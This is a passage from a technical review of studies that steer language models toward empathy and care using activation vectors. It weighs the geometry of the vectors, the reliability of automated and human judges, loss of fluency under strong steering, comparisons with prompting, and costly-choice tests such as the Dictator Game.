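Feng and colleagues describe their trait vectors as approximately orthogonal (roughly at right angles), apart from opposites such as "outgoing" and "solitary", which point in nearly opposite directions. If so, a developer could adjust compassion without changing the rest of a model's personality. But they also found some links between traits, such as a positive cosine between the vectors for "nervous" and "careless". More importantly for care, they gave compassion one vector, so their analysis could not show whether compassion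 has parts with different directions.

### Three vectors for one trait

Ha and colleagues tested this by building a separate vector for each component of EPITOME (emotional reaction, interpretation and exploration) in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

Their search over layers pointed to the middle of the network. A strength of 1 raised every intended score at both layer 15 and layer 19, but a strength of −1 lowered all of them only at layer 15. Layer 19 fell short mainly because of Qwen's exploration score, so the result is better evidence for a middle region than for one special layer.

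The table gives the change in the intended score, on the scale from 0 to 2, at layer 15 with a strength of 1. The EPITOME classifier's figure comes first and GPT-5-mini's second.

| Component steered | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | +0.08 / +0.14 | +0.10 / +0.14 | +0.12 / +0.23 |
| Exploration | +0.57 / +0.27 | +0.12 / +0.11 | +0.05 / +0.08 |
| Interpretation | +0.32 / +0.03 | +0.16 / −0.06 | +0.35 / +0.09 |

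The two automated judges give broadly similar scores for emotional reaction and exploration, but different scores for interpretation. For Qwen at a strength of 2, interpretation rose by 0.47 on the classifier's scores and did not rise on GPT-5-mini's, partly because GPT-5-mini had already given most unsteered replies nearly full marks. The classifier mostly scores interpretation as 0 or 2 and rarely as 1, so a small change in wording can look like a large change in understanding.

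The classifier seems generous in one of the study's examples. Someone wrote about stopping to lie on the grass on the way home. Mistral's steered reply agreed, praised the calming effects of nature and thanked the writer for sharing. The classifier gave this reply 2 for interpretation, up from 0 for the unsteered one, although the steered reply contains hardly any guess about what the writer felt. The study has no human ratings, so it can't show which judge is closer to what a reader would notice.

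The emotional-reaction vectors were also tested on 200 descriptions of distressing situations from another dataset, EmpatheticDialogues. A strength of 1 raised Mistral's score by 0.26 but Llama's by only 0.02. Llama's general fluency fell slightly at that strength. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 8.04 to at most 8.40. At a strength of 2, it rose to as much as 10.13.

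### How the three vectors interact

The three vectors point in very different directions, so empathy does not appear to be one thing inside the model. If it were, their cosines would be close to 1. Across the three models, emotional reaction and exploration are almost at right angles, with cosines from +0.08 to +0.13. Emotional reaction and interpretation have cosines from −0.25 to −0.32, and exploration and interpretation from −0.45 to −0.53. Steering a model towards asking questions therefore also steers it partly away from showing understanding.

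The replies show some of the same conflict. Steering Llama towards exploration raised the exploration score by 0.57 but lowered emotional reaction by 0.23 and interpretation by 0.06. Those two scores also fell in Mistral and Qwen, though by only about 0.02 each in Qwen. Steering towards emotional reaction lowered interpretation in Llama and Mistral but not in Qwen.

The vectors for emotional reaction and exploration are nearly perpendicular, so steering with one should not change the score for the other. Yet steering towards exploration lowered emotional reaction in all three models. Ha and colleagues suggest that questions take up space in the reply that an expression of concern would have filled. If they are right, the conflict comes from limited space in the reply, and a model that could write longer replies might not have it.

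They also tried to separate the vectors by removing from each one whatever it shared with the other two. The negative cosines became positive and barely changed in size. For Llama, −0.45 became +0.45. This change of sign is not evidence about the model, because the geometry guarantees a result close to it. When two vectors have a cosine of *c* and each loses its overlap with the other, the remainders always have a cosine of −*c*.

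The effect on behaviour is more informative. After the removal, the gain from Llama's interpretation vector fell from 0.32 to 0.16, well below the original vector's range of 0.32 to 0.41 in repeat runs with different random sampling. So some of what makes the interpretation vector work is shared with the other two vectors. The exploration vector's gain fell from 0.57 to 0.48, but that drop may be noise, since the original's gain ranged from 0.42 to 0.57 in repeat runs.

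Much of this opposition comes from the choice of example replies. Balancing their scores on the other components also moved Llama's cosine between emotional reaction and interpretation closer to zero, from −0.40 to −0.12. Cosines near −0.1 would be expected from nearly independent directions, so this result weakens the claim that the components conflict but does not support the idea that they are a single direction.

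### Persona prompts mostly move something else

A prompt can also make a model's replies warmer or colder, and Ha and colleagues asked whether it does so by moving the activations along the same three vectors. They gave the models ten personas, such as "cynical person", "engineer" and "female", and compared each with plain "person". For each persona they computed the average shift in the activations at layer 15, and then the share of it that the three vectors could account for:

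$$f = \frac{\lVert Q^{\top}\bar d \rVert^{2}}{\lVert \bar d \rVert^{2}}$$

*d̄* is the average shift, and the columns of *Q* are three perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the empathy vectors. The fraction of the shift that lies in that space, *f*, averaged between 2.6% and 3.1%, depending on the model. Three random directions would capture less than 0.1%, so the overlap is probably not an accident, but about 97% of the shift lies outside that space.

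The 3% figure is easy to over-read. It measures squared length, so the part inside the space is about 17% as long as the whole shift. More importantly, the whole shift includes everything the persona changes. Telling a model that it is an engineer presumably alters its vocabulary and interests, and we wouldn't expect empathy vectors to account for those. The researchers also averaged the persona activations over every token of the reply but built the vectors from last tokens only, which may have reduced the overlap.

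A narrower comparison, using the "cynical person" prompt, is more persuasive. That prompt lowered emotional-reaction scores by 0.55 in Llama, 0.74 in Qwen and 0.39 in Mistral, much larger changes than steering produced at a strength of 1. Yet no persona changed the activations' cosine with the emotional-reaction vector by more than 0.055. Models can evidently become much colder in tone without moving far along the direction found by subtraction. Prompts can also shift different components of empathy in opposite directions. The "empathetic person" prompt raised Llama's emotional-reaction score by 0.18 and lowered its interpretation score by 0.25.

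In one test, steering with a single vector did not correct a bias in Llama's replies. Without steering, the replies scored 0.11 lower on emotional reaction when the prompt said "black person" than when it said "person". Steering with the emotional-reaction vector raised both scores, but the gap grew to 0.18. The test covered one model and 200 posts, so the widening may not be real.

The other 97% isn't random, since five principal components account for 27 to 30% of it, but what it contains is unclear. One candidate is how closely a persona resembles the model's default assistant. In a study Lambert describes, Lu and colleagues found that this was the largest source of variation among persona vectors they extracted for more than 275 characters, from engineers to tricksters. A persona prompt may shift replies along that axis and alter their warmth as a side effect, though Ha and colleagues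 did not test this.

### What a single care vector would do

Someone could still build one vector by adding the three together. Feng and colleagues found that sums of this kind usually work as expected. For example, adding an "outgoing" vector to a "compassionate" one raised a model's scores for both extraversion and agreeableness.

The cosines allow a rough prediction of what a combined empathy vector would do. If the three vectors have length one, the component of their sum along each vector is 1 plus that vector's cosines with the other two. For Llama, that gives 0.79 for emotional reaction, 0.63 for exploration and only 0.26 for interpretation. The combined vector would make replies warmer and more inquisitive but do little for understanding, and an overall empathy score could rise without revealing this weakness. With the cosines from the balanced examples, the component for interpretation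 is 0.74, which mostly removes the problem. This is only arithmetic, since Ha and colleagues left combined vectors to future work, but it suggests that balancing the examples would help more than using a more sophisticated formula to combine the vectors.

A vector built from replies that someone has simply labelled "caring" and "uncaring" is also a mixture, with proportions that depend on the examples.

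Many different vectors may have the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) compared difference-of-means vectors with principal components for five traits, including politeness and agreeableness, in one Llama and one Qwen model. The cosine similarity between the two vectors for a trait ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet trait classifiers gave the steered replies similar scores. For agreeableness in Llama, the cosine similarity was −0.33, and the scores differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

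Their explanation is that the later layers ignore many directions. Let *J* be the matrix that converts a small push at the steered layer into changes in the next-token scores. If the later layers ignore a direction *v*₀, so that *Jv*₀ = 0, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

and adding *v*₀ to the steering vector changes nothing in the output. Infinitely many vectors would then steer equally well, and success at steering could not single out the one that represents the trait. The proof covers only pushes small enough for this linear approximation to hold.

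The experiments support a weaker conclusion than the proof. They compared steered replies with other steered replies, so the differences would also be small if neither vector had much effect. In Qwen, adding a perpendicular direction of the same length as the steering vector moved the next-token scores 85 to 105% as far as the steering vector did, so it plainly affected the later layers. The classifiers failed to detect a change in the text, which is a reason to distrust a single trait score as proof that a vector means what its label suggests.

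Besides adding a direction, Zou and colleagues recommend the stronger tests of removing it to see whether the behaviour disappears, and then restoring it to see whether the behaviour returns. Removal would be especially useful for care, because a model that stayed warm after losing its emotional-reaction direction would have to be producing warmth some other way, as the persona results suggest it can. Ha and colleagues' negative steering is similar, but it pushes activations towards the uncaring side instead of deleting the direction, so it can't show whether a model needs that direction to write a caring reply.

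## How adding the direction changes empathic language

Adding an empathy direction to a model's activations tends to make its replies sound warmer, but usually only a little. In the most careful study so far, the increase ranged from almost nothing to about a quarter of the difference in warmth between a model's replies to distressed people and its replies to factual questions. There is little evidence that human readers notice. Researchers also don't yet know whether steering makes replies more understanding, mainly because automated judges are bad at scoring understanding.

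### Choices at generation time

Researchers differ widely in which layers and tokens they steer and how strongly. Jisun picked a separate layer for each model and each kind of empathy, choosing the one where the direction best separated high-empathy from low-empathy examples after correcting for their wording. These ranged from layer 5 in Llama-3.1-8B to layer 40 of 42 in Gemma-2-9b. *Conversations* (Chebrolu, Yeo and Jaidka, 2025) steered at layers 2 and 3, as did the same team's *From Passive to Persuasive*. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026) steered every layer at once. A vector added at layer 40 of 42 acts almost directly on word choice, while one added at layer 2 first passes through nearly the whole network.

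Jisun added the vector at every token, including those in the user's message, so steering changed both how the model processed the message and how it wrote the reply. The emotional-support studies steered only the last 15 tokens.

Diallo and colleagues add the vector at every layer, so the useful strengths in their study look small, at around 0.15. Over 32 layers, these additions total nearly five whole vectors if the layers' vectors point in similar directions. Jisun measures strength in standard deviations of the activations along the vector, which accounts for activations varying more along some directions than others. But two vectors with the same α can then change the activations by very different amounts, which complicates any comparison with random directions.

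Researchers can also remove a direction instead of adding more of it. If *u* is the steering vector scaled to length one, then

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

deletes whatever part of the activation lies along *u*. For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *u* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Besides testing whether the model needs the direction, removal has a practical advantage. A model's replies to distressed people often score near the top of the scale already, which leaves plenty of room for a drop and little for a rise.

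### When the text falls apart

*From Passive to Persuasive* tests eight steering strengths on 100 text-message conversations and chooses a strength of 2. That strength raised the probability that a classifier called the reply positive from 0.50 to 0.92, but it also tripled perplexity, from 18 to 55. A strength of 2.5 added only another 0.04 to the probability and raised perplexity to 90. At 4, perplexity reached 450. The paper describes the loss of fluency at 2 as moderate, which seems to understate a tripling of perplexity.

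The highest safe strength depends on the layer. In Jisun's experiments, about 80% of the tokens in a normal reply were distinct. Adding the cognitive vector at layer 40 of Gemma with a strength of 8 cut that to 13%, which means the model was mostly repeating itself. At layer 12, the affective vector caused no such drop even at a strength of 24.

Repetition is easy to detect, but models start inventing facts at lower steering strengths. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered thirteen models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters as they summarised conversations, news and scientific papers. Above a strength of about 2, the models invented facts that suited the steered property, and at higher strengths they began to loop through related words. Steering for sentiment caused more invention than steering for readability. Larger models stayed coherent and faithful at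 strengths that badly degraded smaller ones.

The invention stage is more worrying for emotional support because the text still reads fluently. In *From Passive to Persuasive*, one steered reply to a friend's message about beach plans told a story about some men who had been drinking all day, though no one had mentioned them earlier in the conversation.

### Two facets of empathy in three models

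Jisun's August 2026 study separately tested two of EPITOME's components: emotional reaction, the affective facet, which it calls "resonance", and interpretation, the cognitive facet, which it calls "recognition". For each facet, Jisun built a difference-of-means vector in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9b and Qwen2.5-7B from 100 high-scoring and 100 low-scoring replies. The models answered 50 prompts, 40 emotional and 10 factual, at steering strengths from −8 to 8. They always picked the most probable next token, so random sampling did not affect the comparison between strengths.

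Two language models, GPT-4o and Moonshot AI's moonshot-v1-128k, rated each reply from 1 to 7 for affective and cognitive empathy. A retrained EPITOME classifier scored the replies from 0 to 2. Before interpreting any result, Jisun checked whether each judge could distinguish unsteered replies to emotional prompts from unsteered replies to factual ones. A judge that can't detect that difference can't be relied on to detect the effect of a steering vector.

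All three judges passed this check for affective empathy. The table gives the classifier's scores.

| Model | Gap between emotional and factual replies | Gain from adding resonance (0 to 8) | Gain as a share of the gap | Change over the full range (−8 to 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.10 | +0.29 | 26% | +0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.39 | +0.11 | 8% | +0.25 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 1.29 | +0.05 | 4% | +0.06 |

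The gains are averages over all 50 prompts, but nearly all of the improvement came from the emotional ones. If the 10 factual prompts contributed nothing, Qwen's average gain on the other 40 was about 0.36.

Only the result for Qwen is convincing. Llama's gain appeared at layer 10, where the vector best separates the raw examples, but disappeared at layer 5, the layer chosen after correcting for wording. This suggests that wording accounts for some of the gain. In Gemma, Jisun tried strengths up to 24 in case a strength of 8 had been too weak, but the gain never exceeded 0.05.

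The language-model judges' ratings only partly supported the Qwen result. GPT-4o's affective rating rose by 0.66 points over the full range, less than the one-point threshold Jisun had set for practical importance, and the second judge's ratings did not confirm the rise.

### What random directions rule out

Large pushes change text whatever their direction, so Jisun repeated the steering with random vectors. At the same α, they barely altered the replies. A sentence-comparison model scored the similarity between steered and unsteered text at 0.94 to 0.98 for the random vectors and around 0.8 for the recognition vectors. This is weaker evidence that the empathy vectors are special than it appears, because α is measured in standard deviations and activations vary less along a random direction, so the same α gives a smaller push.

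When Jisun gave the random vectors the same length as the recognition vectors, both changed the text about equally. In Qwen, for example, the amount of rewriting was 0.79 with random vectors and 0.78 with recognition vectors. The amount of rewriting therefore reflects the length of the added vector and does not measure empathy.

The affective score held up better against random controls. Twelve random vectors of the same length as the resonance vector changed it by an average of +0.016 in Qwen and −0.006 in Llama, and none matched the resonance vector's gain. With only twelve controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 13, or about 0.08, so this is only supporting evidence. The recognition vector did not raise the affective score in any model, so it is unlikely that just any empathy-related vector would raise it.

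Human EPITOME labels determined both the vector and the classifier that scored the result. If the replies labelled "high" contain many phrases like "I'm so sorry", the vector will produce such phrases and the classifier will score them highly, even if they don't make readers feel any better. No automated score can measure whether they do.

### A flat score from an insensitive judge

Adding the recognition vector did not raise the cognitive score in any of the three models. The judges mostly can't measure cognitive empathy, so this result doesn't clearly show that steering failed.

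The two language-model judges hardly agreed about it. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.24 for Llama's replies, 0.44 for Gemma's and −0.02 for Qwen's, compared with 0.70 to 0.84 for affective empathy. The classifier could not tell Qwen's emotional replies from its factual ones. In a test on 617 labelled replies, it never gave the middle score, so in practice it only distinguishes 0 from 2.

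Jisun then wrote 16 pairs of replies to emotional prompts. Both replies in a pair had the same warm opening and closing, but one named what the person was going through and the other offered a generic acknowledgement. The classifier scored the more understanding reply higher in 11 of the 16 pairs, by an average of 0.12, a difference that could be due to chance. A vector that made replies this much more understanding would probably not have noticeably changed the score.

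A bathroom scale that gives the same reading before and after someone puts a letter in their pocket doesn't show that letters weigh nothing. In terms of probability, a flat result changes the odds by the ratio of how often it would occur without an effect to how often it would occur with one:

$$\frac{P(\text{no effect}\mid\text{flat})}{P(\text{effect}\mid\text{flat})} = \frac{P(\text{flat}\mid\text{no effect})}{P(\text{flat}\mid\text{effect})}\times\frac{P(\text{no effect})}{P(\text{effect})}$$

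If a good judge finds no change 95% of the time when the vector has no effect and 10% of the time when it has one, that finding should raise someone's confidence that the vector does nothing from 50% to about 90%. If a poor judge finds no change 95% of the time when there is no effect and 85% of the time when there is one, the same finding should raise it only to 53%. Jisun therefore calls the effect of adding the recognition vector "unmeasurable" rather than zero.

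Six volunteers compared eight pairs of replies that Jisun had written to differ in warmth. Excluding six answers of "same", they picked the warmer reply in 23 of 42 judgments, when guessing would give 21. On eight pairs written to differ in understanding, they picked the more understanding reply in 21 of 47 judgments. When they compared Qwen's steered replies with its unsteered ones, they preferred the steered reply 13 times and the unsteered one 16 times, and called the two the same 19 times. This result doesn't show that steering made no difference, because the volunteers couldn't detect even the differences Jisun had written in on purpose. The fault may lie with the pairs rather than the volunteers, since Jisun wrote them all and readers may disagree with Jisun about what sounds warm. In either case, no human evidence supports the gain of 0.29.

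Ha and colleagues' results make the cognitive facet harder to explain. Their interpretation vector raised Llama's classifier score by 0.32 at layer 15. Jisun's recognition vector, built from the same dataset and applied at layer 16, lowered the same model's score by 0.11, which is within noise. The studies used different prompts, and Jisun stopped replies at 90 tokens, but nobody has established which difference explains the gap.

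### Removing the direction

Jisun also deleted each direction from every layer and every token, and compared the results with those from deleting random directions. In Llama and Qwen, the judges' scores barely changed. But those tests used only 15 prompts and could only have detected changes of about one point or more on the 7-point scale.

Gemma was the exception. Deleting its recognition direction lowered the cognitive rating GPT-4o gave its replies by 0.53 points on 15 prompts, and by 0.40 when Jisun repeated the test on 50. The classifier's cognitive score fell from 0.31 to 0.11. This drop is about as large as the gap between Gemma's emotional and factual replies, so a coarse classifier can detect it.

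The deletion also shortened Gemma's replies from about 100 words to 66, and GPT-4o rates longer replies higher. After a correction for length, the drop in GPT-4o's ratings shrank to 0.13 and was no longer distinguishable from noise, while the drop in the classifier's scores stayed at 0.19. The classifier reads only the first 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words, so most of the missing text would not have affected its scores.

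Removing the direction made Gemma's replies measurably worse, which is reasonable evidence that Gemma uses something along that direction when it writes an understanding reply. However, this is only one of nine combinations of model and direction, and a shorter reply may have lost other things that the classifier counts as understanding. Adding more of the direction produced no measurable improvement, so it is a mistake to assume that strengthening a direction will strengthen the behavior that removing it weakens.

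### Emotional support from an early layer

Chebrolu and colleagues chose their layers with attribution patching, which estimates how much particular activations contribute to a model's preference for one word over another. They gave Llama-3.1-8B an opening that calls for a word like "devastating", such as "The floods destroyed entire villages. That's". They also gave it an opening whose listed completion was callous, such as "fine" after news of a child's death. Then they estimated how much the preference would shift if an activation from the first run replaced the matching one in the second. After repeating this for every layer, they chose layer 2 for emotional support and layer 3 for emotional disclosure, which means talking about one's own feelings.

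*From Passive to Persuasive* used 64 such openings and found that nearly all the influence lay in the last 15 tokens. The researchers infer that empathy depends on the immediate conversation, but the method may have found where the prompts differ instead of where empathy originates. The first 35 tokens of each prompt were an instruction. If the instruction was the same in both runs, its activations were identical too, because a token's activations don't depend on later tokens, and replacing an activation with an identical one changes nothing. The early layers could stand out for a related reason. They still hold much of the prompt's wording, so copying their activations comes close to swapping one sentence for the other.

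The vectors came from very few texts. For emotional support, *From Passive to Persuasive* started with one handwritten pair of messages, one sympathetic and one proposing to look at the event "rationally". GPT-4 then generated at least ten more of each kind.

The first study's effects were small. For emotional support, the average score for joyful words rose from 0.125 to 0.135 and the score for positive words from 0.230 to 0.249, about 8% each. Steered replies also used "I" and "me" more often, which Chebrolu and colleagues take as a sign of personal engagement. Neither change necessarily makes a reply more helpful. Someone whose father has just died may not want more joyful words, and using "I" and "me" more often does not always mean paying closer attention to the other person.

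The second study added human ratings. Three annotators scored replies from 1 to 5 without knowing which were steered. "Emotional quality" covers whether the tone is suited to the situation, proportionate and consistent. The table shows the results for single replies.

| Condition | Replies rated | Emotional quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered at one layer, last 15 tokens | 46 | 3.50 | 3.53 |
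| Steered at every layer and token | 17 | 2.61 | 2.76 |
| Unsteered | 13 | 2.38 | 2.54 |
| Instruction to be supportive | 12 | 2.22 | 2.20 |

Steered replies scored 1.12 points higher in emotional quality than unsteered replies, a large gain, but with only 13 unsteered replies it could be chance. After correction for the number of tests, the steered and unsteered replies did not differ significantly on any dimension. Steering at one layer did significantly better than steering at every layer. That comparison puts steering at every layer at a disadvantage, because that method adds a vector computed at one early layer to all the others, where the same vector may represent something else.

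The share of positive replies rose from 0.33 to about 0.78 over several turns, which the study reports as a growing effect. Steering can't explain the rise, because the share was about 0.78 with or without steering.

### What 190 readers noticed

Diallo and colleagues ran a much larger human test, on emotional tone instead of empathy. They computed vectors for joy, sadness, fear, anger, disgust and surprise from about 54,000 labelled Reddit comments, subtracting the average for the other emotions from the average for the target. They used an "uncensored" variant of Llama-3-8B because it was easier to steer. The model answered 19 prompts, such as a request to comment on a customer's review, at eight steering strengths from 0 to 0.35. Ten native English speakers rated the texts for each prompt from 0 to 7, giving over 7,000 ratings from 190 people.

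| Emotion | Average rating at strength 0 | Average rating at strength 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Readers clearly noticed the steering for every emotion except surprise. Ratings for joy peaked at 4.63 at a strength of 0.30 and fell at higher strengths. For most emotions, the texts became harder to understand above a strength of about 0.15 to 0.2, so the highest-rated texts were already less clear.

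Steering towards anger also made texts seem more disgusted and sad. An emotion classifier detected little besides the target emotion. A developer who relied on it could steer a support model towards sadness to convey sympathy without noticing that its replies also seemed frightened or bitter to readers.

The classifier's scores for the target emotion correlated with readers' ratings at 0.78 on average. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because each correlation compares just eight averages, and any two measures that rise steadily with steering strength will correlate well. Individual readers' ratings were not very consistent, with reliability between 0.24 and 0.43 for the five emotions that worked. Averaging over ten readers raised reliability to between 0.71 and 0.87, which is a good reason to distrust panels as small as Jisun's.

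The study shows that people can perceive a steered emotion in text. Empathy is harder to produce, because an empathic reply to a frightened person doesn't express fear. The model has to respond to the reader's feelings, but a vector for emotional tone only changes which emotion the text expresses.

### Why one vector helps some replies and spoils others

Steering can improve the average score while making some replies worse. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examines whether the examples used to build the vector explain this, testing Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable for behaviours where the difference in activations between the two answers had roughly the same direction in every example.

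Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the first tracks how gentle a reply is. The step from an uncaring reply to a caring one might be (3, 0) for a grieving person and (2, 1) for a lonely person. For a parent whose child has just swallowed bleach, the caring reply is blunter than usual, so the step might be (−2, 1). The average of the three steps is (1, 0.67). Its cosines with the first two steps are 0.83 and 0.99, so adding it helps in those cases. Its cosine with the third is −0.50, so adding it makes the reply to the parent gentler when the parent needs a direct instruction to call for help.

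Steering was also more reliable when positive and negative examples overlapped little along the vector. If they overlap a lot, moving an activation along the vector may leave it among examples of both kinds. Rewriting the prompts in seven styles gave vectors that pointed in different directions, but they performed about equally well and tended to do well or badly on the same behaviours. This suggests that some behaviours don't correspond to a single direction in the model, however carefully someone chooses the examples.

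Care may well be one of those behaviours, because what it requires depends so much on the situation, though the 36 sets don't test this directly. *From Passive to Persuasive* includes an example in which the vector added warmth that the conversation didn't call for. When asked who they had gone sledding with, someone said their roommates, and the steered model replied, "You have grown up into such an amazing person." The paper suggests adjusting the steering strength to the conversation, which would prevent this excess. It would not help the parent in the invented example, who needs the model steered in the opposite direction.

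Jisun's results are more encouraging on this point. The resonance vector raised scores on emotional prompts and barely changed them on factual ones. At least in Qwen, adding the same vector can have different effects on different inputs because the later layers combine it with information from the prompt.

### Steering against a plain instruction

*From Passive to Persuasive* reports a much higher overall rating for steering (3.53) than for prompting (2.20), but the model may not have been trained to follow instructions. The prompt told it to be emotionally intelligent, ask thoughtful questions and avoid generic advice. When the team was searching for a good steering strength, a similar prompt left positive sentiment at 0.50 and perplexity at 18, the same as without it. A model that follows instructions would be unlikely to show no change at all. The team's first study used the base version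 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no training in following instructions. If the second study did too, the comparison shows only that prompting works poorly in a model without that training.

In models that follow instructions, prompting often has a stronger effect than steering. In Ha and colleagues' experiments, the "empathetic person" prompt raised Llama's emotional-reaction score about twice as much as steering at a strength of 1 did, and telling Qwen to ask a follow-up question raised its exploration score about fourteen times as much. Steering did better than prompting on Feng and colleagues' personality benchmark, so which method works better depends on the trait and the test.

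Whether steering has a stronger effect than prompting depends on the size of the model. Braun and colleagues compared the two methods on the sentiment of summaries, scored from −1 to 1. In Llama's 1-billion-parameter model, asking for an optimistic summary raised the average from −0.08 to 0.27. Steering raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and to 0.79 at a strength of 2, which is close to the point where quality starts to suffer. In larger models the two methods were about equally strong, because the effect of prompting grew more with model size. This trend suggests steering has little or no advantage in strength on the largest current systems, although nobody has tested this for empathy.

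Steering and prompting also work together. With steering alone, Braun and colleagues needed a strength of about 1.5 to shift average sentiment by 0.5 in a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters. When they added a matching instruction to the prompt, a steering strength of 0.5 was enough, well below the level at which the text begins to degrade.

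## Whether steering changes choices that cost something

Steering can change how much money a model gives away in an economic game, sometimes by a lot. There is much less evidence that it makes a model put someone's needs ahead of a task, and no published study seems to have tested whether a steered agent gives up anything in real work.

A model could sound kinder in every reply and still choose to keep money rather than help someone. To detect this, an experiment has to give the model a choice where helping means giving something up, such as points, money or progress on a task, and record that choice separately from what the model says.

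*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared 24 unsteered models' descriptions of themselves with their choices. The models rated themselves on 15 statements about altruism and answered 17 either-or questions, such as whether a friend with a free Saturday should relax or help a neighbour move. The average self-rating was 77.5% of the maximum, but the models picked the altruistic option only 65.6% of the time. The size of this gap means little, because a high rating on a seven-point scale isn't a prediction of how often someone will choose to help. The correlation between the two measures is more useful. It was 0.36, too weak to distinguish from zero with 24 models, so a model's description of itself is at best a rough guide to its choices.

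One problem with the choices is that Andric framed them as advice to a friend, so the models were recommending that somebody else make the sacrifice. Another is the either-or format, because when a pilot version offered a balanced option, every model chose it every time.

### Coins or a person in trouble

Cadile's study of empathy-in-action is the most direct attempt to steer a model towards helping others when that means giving something up. Its scenarios come from a set of games. One of them, "The Protector", is a choice between collecting coins and helping a person who is being harassed. Another, "The Listener", involves a suicidal person.

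The empathy directions separated the 15 held-out pairs of texts almost perfectly in all three small models tested, although Cadile picked the best of five layers using those same pairs. Steering with the directions was much less reliable.

| Model | AUROC at the best layer | Steering success | Behaviour under strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 1.00 | 61.7% | Coherent, but needed a strength of 20 for consistent empathy |
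| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 | 65.3% | Coherent from −20 to 20 |
| Dolphin-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 94.4%, towards empathy only | Broke down when Cadile subtracted the direction |

Dolphin is an "uncensored" model, trained to remove the usual safety behaviour. When Cadile steered it away from empathy, Dolphin produced empty replies, repeated the word "move", or wrote fragments of code. Cadile suggests that safety training may help a model's text stay coherent under steering, but the evidence comes from only one uncensored model, and Phi-3 stayed about as coherent as Qwen.

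The success rates come from very few cases. Cadile steered Qwen at eight nonzero strengths and Phi-3 at ten. Qwen's score in each scenario is a multiple of 12.5%, and Phi-3's is a multiple of 10%, which suggests that each strength was scored once per scenario as a pass or a fail. If a pass means that the reply moved in the intended direction, chance alone would give 50%, so 61.7% and 65.3% are only modest improvements.

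Qwen and Phi-3 scored exactly 50% on The Listener at each layer in the detailed results. Cadile interprets this as resistance to steering in safety-critical situations. But half of the steering strengths were positive and half negative, and the unsteered replies to the suicidal person were already highly empathic. The score could therefore mean that subtracting empathy worked while adding it could not make the replies much more empathic, or it could be chance.

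A more basic limitation is that the models only wrote about making a choice. In The Protector, Qwen's reply at a steering strength of −10 noted the harassment and carried on with the coins. At a strength of 10, Qwen wrote that it could not ignore someone in distress and would step in. No game was running, so neither reply gained or lost any coins. Cadile lists testing with output from the actual games as future work.

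Cadile's suspicion that the direction tracks the "absence of task focus" is an especially serious problem here. A vector that only reduced the model's focus on collecting coins would also make it abandon them, which would look just like a sacrifice. Replacing the harassed person with an attractive sunset could test for this. A caring model should keep collecting coins rather than stop for the sunset, as a distracted one would. Each of Cadile's scenarios has a person in need, so the results can't distinguish care from distraction.

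The models' probes also scored the same texts differently. Phi-3 wrote 12 replies, and its own probe's scores correlated with human ratings of their empathy at 0.71. Qwen's and Dolphin's probes scored the same replies, but their scores correlated with those of Phi-3's probe at only −0.06 and 0.18. Cadile attributes this to each model storing empathy along different internal coordinates. That explains why nobody can copy a vector from one model into another, but not why the scores differ, because each probe was built from its own model's activations. The probes seem to differ in which texts they score as empathic, which is a worse problem. But 12 texts are weak evidence. The 95% interval around 0.18 runs from roughly −0.44 to 0.68, so fairly strong agreement remains possible.

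### The features behind a gift

In the Dictator Game, each dollar the model gives away leaves it with one dollar less, so the cost of helping is clear. Zhang and colleagues used the game to look for the internal features that control giving in Llama-3.1-8B.

They compared the model's activations at the end of the "generous" and "selfish" prompts, and used sparse autoencoders to break the difference down into features. To avoid features that depended on one wording, they repeated the comparison with eight other pairs of prompts that, for example, changed the sum of money or replaced "generous" with "prosocial". They kept only features that were among the strongest in their layer every time and always pointed the same way. They then took the top 2,048 of these, out of more than eight million features in the model's 32 layers.

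They then sorted the features by the kinds of question that activated them:

$$D = \frac{S_2 - S_1}{S_2 + S_1}$$

*S*₂ is the number of times the feature was activated across 90 questions that need several steps of reasoning, such as school maths problems, counting each question at most once. *S*₁ is the same count for 90 questions that call for a quicker judgement, such as whether a film review is positive. A feature active on 60 of the first kind and 20 of the second has a *D* of 0.5. After dropping features that were rarely active, the researchers labelled the top third "System 2" (deliberative) and the bottom third "System 1" (intuitive), which gave 328 and 327 features.

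To test whether these features affect giving, the researchers ran the generous prompt and replaced the features' activations with the values recorded under the selfish prompt. Replacing the deliberative features cut average giving by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing the intuitive ones cut it by 1.0 point, and replacing a random set of the unlabelled features cut it by 0.6. Using values from the generous prompt while running the selfish one raised giving in a similar pattern. Without any intervention, average giving differs by 27 points between the two prompts, so the deliberative features alone account for a little over a third of the gap.

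The deliberative features may simply help the model write its answer, so their effect is not clear evidence that it reasons its way to generosity. These features are most common in layers 21 to 26, fairly close to the output, and maths questions naturally activate features for numbers. One example, at layer 28, makes the model more likely to write "zero" or "0". Another, at layer 23, promotes "split" and "50". Changing features like these would change the number the model is about to write, whether or not it had weighed the other player's interests in earlier layers.

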